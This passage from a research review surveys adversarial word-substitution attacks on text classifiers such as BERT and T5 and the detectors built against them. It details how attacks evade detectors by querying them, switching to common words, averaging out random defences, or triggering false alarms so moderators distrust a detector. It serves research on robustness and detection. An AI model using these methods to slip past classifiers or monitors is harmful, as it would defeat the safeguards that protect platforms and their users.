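HydraText had the highest similarity in all 15 combinations of dataset and classifier, and changed the fewest words in 14. It had or tied for the highest success rate in nine. The comparison with PSO is fairer than the one with TextFooler, because TextFooler uses different substitutes. HydraText's main drawback is that it needs two to four times as many queries as TextFooler in the table. *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats efficiency, success and imperceptibility as competing goals in its re-evaluation of eight attacks.

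HydraText maximises similarity, so the human ratings are more informative than its high similarity scores. Five film fans labelled altered MR reviews and rated their naturalness from 1 (machine-generated) to 5 (human-written). Their majority label matched the original's for 77.8% of HydraText's reviews, compared with 66.7% for PSO and 63.0% for GADe, an attack that uses only the classifier's label. The naturalness scores were 3.59, 3.18 and 2.96, respectively. HydraText had no term for naturalness, so staying close to the original seems to have both preserved the reviews' meaning and made them read more naturally.

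In one set of examples, the original review calls a film "as saccharine as it is disposable". HydraText replaces "disposable" with "expendable", GADe replaces it with "usable", and PSO replaces it with "convenient". All three sentences are grammatical, but only HydraText's keeps roughly the same meaning as the original.

HydraText can still rank a change that reverses the meaning above one that preserves it. Liu and colleagues give replacing "good" with "bad" as an example of an invalid attack, but their ranking doesn't exclude it. If that single change flips the label, it ranks above any version that needs two faithful synonyms, because similarity is only used to break ties. The protection comes from the list of substitutes, which should not contain antonyms. The judges disagreed with the original label on 22.2% of HydraText's reviews, though some of these were probably ordinary mistakes,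 since participants in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues mislabelled about 11% of unaltered reviews.

Liu and colleagues suggest adding fluency and naturalness as objectives. An attack could use the anomaly score as one of these, for example to choose between versions that are equally close to the original. A natural sentence with a different meaning would then benefit less from its low score than it does under a simple threshold.

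### Checking whether the label survives

Researchers increasingly use language models both to write adversarial texts and to check them. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), a language model proposed the substitutes, and people and GPT-4 evaluated the results. Both favoured the new attack over earlier ones by a significant margin.

A model can check labels with little human effort by reading only the altered text and choosing a label, which is then compared with the original's correct label. But the checker is also a text classifier and can make the same mistakes as the victim. If the attack uses the checker during its search, it may find texts that fool both models, much like the second-order examples that exploit a similarity model. Running the check only after the attack reduces this risk. Researchers would also need to run the checker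 on unaltered texts to measure its ordinary error rate, and compare a sample of its answers with people's.

Human checks show how much meaning an attack can lose while its output remains fluent. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) started with a model that paraphrases sentences and trained it further to fool a classifier. In a small test on sentences from financial news, the original model's paraphrases always kept the correct label but rarely fooled the classifier. The further-trained model fooled it much more often, but only 59% of its adversarial texts kept the label. For the most successful rival attack, the figure was 50%. The paper warns against comparing such rates across studies, because they depend on the judges, their instructions and the dataset.

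The loss was greater in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a competition to attack classifiers that assess whether a text is credible. People judged that only 11% of its adversarial examples preserved the meaning, much lower than the automatic score. In a sample the team examined, about half the texts contained new false information, as when "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter reversed the original claim, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack". A detector of unnatural text is unlikely to flag either sentence, but a fact-checking classifier should change its answer in the second case because the claim is reversed.

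The same check on the Shanghai group's constrained texts could substantially change their results. If 90% of TextFooler's constrained successes on MR kept their correct label, its success rate would fall from 35.2% to 31.7%. If only 60% did, it would fall to 21.1%, and BERT would be considerably more robust than even Wang and colleagues reported.

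## How attacks and detectors adapt to each other

Most published tests of detectors use attacks that ran without access to the detector. With the anomaly-score constraint, the attack checks whether the detector accepts a text, but it doesn't search for words that would evade the detector, and the detector never changes. A real spammer whose messages stop getting through will try something else, and the owner of the filter will respond.

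Research on images gives a reason to expect detectors to do worse once attackers adapt. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten recently proposed detectors. They concluded that adversarial images need not have the traits these detectors relied on.

### Detecting attacks by word frequency

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) based their detector, FGWS, on how the words that attacks remove differ from the words they insert. They measured a word's frequency as $\phi$, the natural logarithm of its count in the classifier's training data. When the PWWS attack altered IMDB reviews, the words it removed had an average $\phi$ of 6.9 and the words it inserted averaged 4.4, or roughly 1,000 occurrences compared with 80.

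FGWS looks for such swaps in three steps:

1. Find every word $x$ in the text $X$ for which $\phi(x)$ is below a threshold $\delta$.
2. For each of these words, collect similar words $S(x)$ from WordNet and a set of word vectors. Choose the most common one, $x' = \arg\max_{w \in S(x)} \phi(w)$, and use it if it is more common than $x$.
3. Call the new text $X'$. If $y$ is the label that the classifier gave to $X$, flag $X$ when

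$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma$$

Here $f(X)_y$ is the classifier's probability for the label $y$, and $\gamma$ is a second threshold. In one example, PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous" in a favourable review, and the classifier labelled the result negative with 56.3% probability. FGWS restored both original words, and the probability of "negative" fell to 0.1%. The difference of 0.562 is easily large enough to flag the review.

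Mozes and colleagues set $\gamma$ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of a separate set of unaltered reviews. With this setting, it detected 76.4% of PWWS's successful attacks on IMDB, with a false positive rate of 9.3%, and 65.6% on SST-2, with a false positive rate of 11.4%.

An attacker could try to evade FGWS by using only common words. In preliminary experiments, Mozes and colleagues restricted attacks to substitutes as common as the words they replaced. The attacks did much worse because they had fewer words to choose from. The researchers left open whether FGWS would catch the attacks that still succeeded.

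### When the attacker can query the detector

In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) tested FGWS and their own detector, RS&V, against attacks that could query the detector. They are at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and are not part of the Shanghai group.

RS&V relies on the idea that an attack's substitutions work together, so changing some of them can undo their effect. In news items altered by TextFooler, blanking out 40% of the words at random corrected about half of the classifier's mistakes, while its accuracy on unaltered items stayed above 90%. Random synonyms worked better than blanks because they preserve more of the meaning.

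For each text, RS&V does the following:

1. Choose words at random, up to 60% of the text (80% for IMDB), leaving out the most common words.
2. Replace each chosen word with a random synonym. Repeat both steps to make 25 versions, $x_1, \dots, x_{25}$.
3. Add up the classifier's raw scores for each label over all the versions. If the winning label, $\arg\max \sum_i f(x_i)$, differs from the classifier's label for the text itself, flag the text and use the winning label instead.

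FGWS can also correct labels by using the classifier's prediction for the text with the common words put back. The table therefore gives the classifier's accuracy on attacked news items after each detector's corrections. The first figure is for attacks run against the classifier alone, and the second is for attacks that could also query the detector. The classifier is a convolutional network, an older design than BERT. HLA is an attack that uses only the classifier's label.

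| Attack | No detector (%) | FGWS (%) | RS&V (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot | 43.6 | 76.2 → 48.3 | 84.1 → 83.3 |
| PWWS | 37.1 | 75.8 → 45.4 | 85.1 → 81.4 |
| PSO | 36.4 | 76.2 → 42.7 | 86.8 → 84.8 |
| TextFooler | 24.8 or 34.8 | 77.5 → 50.7 | 86.0 → 85.0 |
| HLA | 41.9 | 80.0 → 50.9 | 88.1 → 89.4 |

(The paper gives two different figures for TextFooler without a detector, and one is probably a typing error.)

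Excluding TextFooler, FGWS raised accuracy by 33 to 40 percentage points against attacks that did not account for it, but by only 5 to 9 points once those attacks could query it. Wang, Xiong and He suggest that the attacks switched to common words, which FGWS does not replace. If so, the shortage of common substitutes that Mozes and colleagues observed was not enough to protect this classifier.

RS&V lost at most 3.7 points. Its designers think the randomness makes it hard for an attack to tell which substitutions help, because the same text can get a different score each time. It may also be that few suitable texts exist, since an altered text must still mislead the classifier after many of its words have changed again. An attacker could overcome the randomness by repeating each query and averaging the scores, but that wouldn't help if there were hardly any suitable texts to find. The paper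 doesn't report an attack that does this, and the test covers only one dataset and one classifier.

Both detectors compare the classifier's output before and after words are changed. They don't measure how natural the text sounds, so a text that evades them could still look odd to a reader.

### Rewriting flagged texts at random

The Shanghai group's defence also uses randomness, but it rewrites only the texts its detector flags. It produces three versions of each and averages BERT's predictions on them. In the conference paper, Wang and colleagues pick the three rewriting methods at random from six: translating the text into another language and back, replacing words with a language model's suggestions, inserting adverbs, changing tenses, substituting synonyms, and contracting or expanding phrases such as "do not".

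On MR, this raised BERT's accuracy from 16.7% to 66.8% under TextFooler, from 13.3% to 61.5% under BERT-Attack, and from 16.3% to 57.5% under DeepWordBug. Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose slightly, from 86.4% to 87.0%, because the researchers had also trained the classifier on rewritten texts.

A rival defence called SAFER averages predictions over random variants of every text, flagged or not. On MR, its accuracy was only 55.3% under TextFooler and 79.0% on unaltered reviews. On SST-2, it did slightly better under attack than Wang and colleagues' system (75.1% against 73.3%). Wang and colleagues found that if their system rewrote every text, its accuracy would rise by 5 to 7 points under attack but fall by 1 to 3 points on ordinary text, so the detector helps mainly by preventing ordinary text from being rewritten.

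Wang and colleagues' journal paper shows how misleading it can be to test against a fixed set of attacked texts. They applied four rewriting methods to SST-2 reviews in two tests. In one, they rewrote the texts after the attack had finished. In the other, they rewrote every text that the attack submitted during its search, so the attack could respond to the results. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, with neither extra training nor the detector.

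| Rewriting method | TextFooler: after | TextFooler: during | BERT-Attack: after | BERT-Attack: during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 36.2 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Random synonyms | 59.6 | 74.5 | 35.2 | 68.5 |
| Random adverbs | 54.9 | 71.0 | 43.7 | 61.0 |
| Language model's suggestions | 57.2 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 59.5 |
| Translation and back | 76.6 | 36.0 | 54.1 | 8.5 |

Translation corrected the most mistakes in finished attacks, but it did not help against attacks that could respond to it. Wang and colleagues explain that the translation system is itself a neural network, so an attack can find texts that still work after translation. Translation systems also often return the same output for the same input, which may help the attack by giving it consistent feedback. The other methods did better against attacks that could respond to them than against finished attacks, probably because their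 randomness gave the attack misleading feedback about which words to change.

### An attack that averages out the randomness

Researchers who attack image classifiers have a standard answer to random defences. They estimate the classifier's average response over many random transformations and change the image in the direction that shifts this average. Wang and colleagues adapted the idea to text, using a version of their defence that replaces words in flagged texts with random synonyms. For each candidate text $X'$, the attack makes five random variants, $t_1(X'), \dots, t_5(X')$, submits them all, and uses the average score:

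$$\bar{F}(X') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} F(t_i(X'))$$

This lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 66.2% to 60.1% on MR, and by 1.9 to 6.5 points on the other datasets. Under BERT-Attack, accuracy fell by 2.8 to 7.4 points. Wang and colleagues call the effect quite limited, but TextFooler's success rate on MR rose from 23.4% to 30.4%, which means it fooled the system on nearly a third more reviews.

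They give several reasons for the small gain. An image attack uses the average to find a direction to move in, and it can move any distance. A word-substitution attack can only choose among a limited number of texts, so averaging mainly helps it discard those whose effect disappears after rewriting. Texts that keep their effect may be too rare to find in a reasonable number of queries. Five variants are also very few. If the random errors are independent, averaging five scores reduces the typical error only by a factor of about 2.2 ($\sqrt{5}$).

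A more serious weakness of the test is that the attack did not try to evade the detector. The defence passes texts that the detector misses to BERT unchanged. In the same paper, for 39.8% of the MR reviews that BERT would otherwise label correctly, TextFooler produced a text that the detector missed and that fooled BERT. If these texts were submitted to the complete defence, accuracy would be about 86.2% × (1 − 0.398) = 51.9%. The table compares this estimate with the results of the two attacks that Wang and colleagues ran on the defence.

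| Dataset | Ordinary TextFooler (%) | With averaging (%) | Estimate for undetected texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 66.2 | 60.1 | 51.9 |
| SST-2 | 72.3 | 65.8 | 59.4 |
| IMDB | 89.2 | 87.3 | 53.7 |
| MNLI | 68.1 | 63.4 | 45.9 |

These estimates are rough because the classifier inside the defence had extra training. They also assume that the attacker can tell whether the detector has accepted a text and can see BERT's scores without the random changes, as someone with copies of both models could. Even so, the differences are large enough that 66.2% is not a safe estimate of how the defence would perform against a well-informed attacker.

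### Attacks that cause false alarms

An attacker can also make a detector useless without evading it. In *RedHerring Attack*, Jonathan Rusert aims to discredit the detector by making it flag texts that the classifier has labelled correctly. Human moderators who see this happen repeatedly may stop trusting the detector or switch it off.

Rusert tested the attack on four datasets and three detectors: FGWS, WDR and UAPAD. WDR removes each word in turn and measures how the classifier's scores change, and UAPAD checks whether a small, fixed disturbance changes the classifier's label. Rusert measured a detector's accuracy as the share of texts it did not flag. On average, FGWS was about 60 percentage points less accurate on the altered texts than on the originals, and the other two were nearly 40 points less accurate. The classifiers usually became more accurate, because the attack rejected any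 change that would cause a mistake.

Three people then saw a set of texts with the classifier's label and the detector's verdict, and decided whether each text was an attack. Their majority decision agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts and 67% of texts altered by PWWS, but only 41% of those altered by RedHerring.

The attack also worked when the classifier was T5, a language model that generates its label as text. Rusert argues that stronger classifiers make this attack easier because they are more likely to keep the correct label while the attack targets the detector. T5 is small by current standards, so the result is only weak evidence about much larger models.

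As a first defence, Rusert suggests ignoring the detector's alarm when the classifier is very confident. With a cut-off of about 90%, FGWS's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 82.6% on RedHerring's news items but fell from 96.8% to 88.9% on PWWS's. However, attacks could exploit this defence by continuing until the classifier is confident in the wrong label. The modified attacks of Yin and colleagues usually stop at 90% confidence, so they would reach the level at which the defence starts ignoring alarms.

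### Retraining on the texts that got through

Wang and colleagues propose repeatedly retraining their detector on the texts that evade it, but they leave this to future work and report no results.

If the process converged on a good detector, the constrained success rate would fall from round to round while the false positive rate stayed low. The process could also cycle. A detector trained to flag rare substitutes might push the attack towards common ones. If the detector were then retrained only on common substitutes, it might stop flagging rare ones, and the attack could return to them. Keeping the texts from every round in the training data would reduce this risk.

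The detector could also run short of new training examples. MR has about 9,000 training reviews. At the conference paper's rates, TextFooler would produce roughly 2,700 undetected texts from them in the first round (9,000 × 0.864 × 0.352). If each round halved the success rate, the next would produce about 1,350. In its original training, the TextFooler detector kept improving until it had about 4,000 examples, so later rounds might produce too few to improve it much. SST-2 has 67,000 training texts, so a shortage would take longer to develop there.

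Rusert did one round of something similar, retraining the WDR detector on texts that RedHerring had altered and then running the attack again on new film reviews. The table shows the detector's accuracy in percent before and after retraining.

| Classifier | Ordinary test | Under a new RedHerring attack |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 77.1 → 75.1 | 11.0 → 16.4 |
| ALBERT | 55.5 → 60.1 | 2.8 → 11.6 |
| T5 | 75.7 → 73.2 | 4.0 → 12.4 |

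The retrained detectors still failed on more than 80% of the texts, which is discouraging but weak evidence about the Shanghai group's proposal. RedHerring causes false alarms instead of evading detection, and WDR uses only changes in the classifier's scores. A detector that uses the whole sentence has more information to learn from. One round of retraining also can't show whether the gains would accumulate or fade over further rounds. To test that, researchers would need to report the success rate and the false positive rate for several rounds, with a new attack each time.

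### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection has only a limited advantage over classification if the detector has to work against every possible attack, even though a detector only has to flag a bad input and doesn't have to identify the right label.

The theorem treats the detector and the classifier as one system, $f_{det}$, which either gives a label or rejects the input. Let $d$ be a measure of distance between inputs. The system is robust on an input $x$ with the correct label $y$, up to a distance $\varepsilon$, if

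$$f_{det}(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f_{det}(\hat{x}) \in \{y, \text{reject}\} \ \text{ whenever } d(x, \hat{x}) \leq \varepsilon$$

A robust classifier that can reject inputs must label the original correctly and either reject or correctly label every altered version within distance $\varepsilon$. Tramèr shows how to turn such a system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ on the same inputs.

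The proof is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that the system is robust on a review when an attacker changes up to four words. The new classifier receives a version of the review with up to two changed words and works as follows:

1. Submit the text to the original system. If the system gives a label, use it.
2. If the system rejects the text, search all texts within two word changes of it for one that the system accepts, and use that text's label.

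The search always succeeds, because the original review is at most two changes from the altered one and the system accepts it. The search may find another text first, but that text is also at most two changes from the altered review, so it is at most four from the original. The system is robust at that distance, so any label it gives the text is correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect four errors can correct two.

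The drawback is that the search is usually far too slow to run on images. With words, the search is finite. A 20-word review with 50 possible substitutes for each word has 476,001 versions within two changes, counting the review itself, and about 143 million within three. A researcher with enough time could search every version within two changes, but longer texts and more changes quickly make the search impractical.

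Tramèr used the theorem to check whether the published results for 14 image detectors were plausible. In 12 cases, the results implied a classifier much more robust than the best one known at the time. One detector's results, for example, implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which were not designed to evade them.

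The same check can be applied to the Shanghai group's detector. Tramèr estimates the share of inputs on which a system is not robust by adding the false positive rate, the share of attacks that the detector misses, and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For TextFooler on IMDB, that is 2.6 + 16.4 + 7.6 = 26.6%, so the system would be robust on at least 73.4% of reviews if TextFooler were the worst possible attack. But under the anomaly-score constraint, TextFooler finds enough undetected texts that fool BERT to show that the system is robust on at most about 55% of reviews. The detection rates alone therefore overstate the protection, even if no one designs a better attack.

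### Whether the theorem applies to words

Tramèr states the theorem for any metric. The proof needs a distance that is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality, $d(x, z) \leq d(x, y) + d(y, z)$. The number of changed words meets both conditions, so the theorem applies to word substitutions when that number is the only limit on the attack.

That limit alone is too loose to be useful, though. Changing "good" to "bad" takes one substitution, and both versions could be genuine reviews with opposite labels. No system can be robust to one substitution on both reviews, because it would have to label the second "negative" to be correct, but label it "positive" or reject it to be robust on the first. The theorem still holds, but there may be few reviews on which any system is robust.

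Real attacks avoid such changes by using synonym lists and similarity limits, which are harder to fit into the proof. A list might allow "bright" for "smart" and "sunny" for "bright", but not "sunny" for "smart". If an attacker changes "smart" to "bright", the classifier's search might then change "bright" to "sunny". The detector's guarantee doesn't cover the resulting text, because the attacker couldn't have changed "smart" directly to "sunny".

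Sentence similarity has the same problem. Two texts can each have a similarity of 0.84 to a third, the minimum that Li, Xu and colleagues proposed, but a similarity of only 0.41 to each other. The proof holds again if the detector is robust to these more distant texts, but that is a stronger requirement than the one in most attack papers.

A weaker form of the theorem therefore holds here. A detector that could handle every chain of two permitted changes could be used to build a classifier that is robust to single changes, though this would require a long search. The theorem isn't about which texts people find natural, and it doesn't rule out a detector that stops the attacks a website actually faces.

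### Newer detectors and attacks

Detectors have improved considerably against attacks not designed to evade them. In *CASN*, Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a model to move the classifier's vectors for a text back towards those of ordinary texts. Their detector measures how far the vectors move, on the assumption that those of attacked texts move further. On SST-2, it had an F1 score of 0.993 against TextFooler, compared with 0.717 for FGWS.

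The new detector did less well against the stricter TextFooler of Morris and colleagues, which uses limits based on human judgements of meaning. Its F1 score was 0.808 on SST-2 and 0.900 on news items. This fits the idea that careful substitutions are harder for both machines and people to spot. But the test also included failed attacks, and the stricter version fails most of the time, so the texts from the two versions may differ in other ways. All the attacks ran with their default settings, and none tried to evade the new detector.

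Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, built a detector called LAROUSSE that needs no examples of attacks. It makes many random flat cuts through the space of the classifier's vectors. For each cut, it takes the side that contains the new text and counts the share of training texts with the same predicted label on that side. The average share is the text's depth:

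$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}_{H}\left[P(H)\right]$$

where $H$ is the side of a random cut that contains $x$ and $P(H)$ is the share of those training texts in it. An unusual text often ends up on a side with few others, so its depth is low, and LAROUSSE flags it.

Colombo and colleagues point out that an attacker can't compute gradients through this calculation, which protects it from gradient-based attacks. This is an advantage over the Mahalanobis distance. But TextFooler and BERT-Attack don't use gradients, and an attacker who could query LAROUSSE might still get past it by trial and error.

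The attack that Enhos and colleagues published in December 2025 does most of its searching in advance. They repeatedly attacked film reviews with a modified TextFooler and scored each substitution, partly by how often it changed the label and how much it lowered the classifier's confidence. The finished attack tries the highest-scoring substitutions first. It succeeded on 99.7% of reviews with an average of 27.5 queries.

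They used the same scores to build a defence that assumes every text has been attacked and reverses the substitutions most likely to have caused a mistake. Against three of four attacks, it outperformed the existing defences they compared it with. An attacker who knew the list could look for substitutions outside it, but this would take more searching.

Websites can monitor queries as well as text. An attacker who submits five variants of each query to average out a random defence becomes easier to notice, since this would raise TextFooler's average on MR from 166 queries per review to about 830. Random defences and query monitoring therefore reinforce each other. This protection is weaker if the attacker can prepare texts on a similar model and submit only the finished versions. Random defences also require more computation from the website. RS&V classifies each text 26 times, which is manageable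 with a small network but demanding when the classifier is a large language model.
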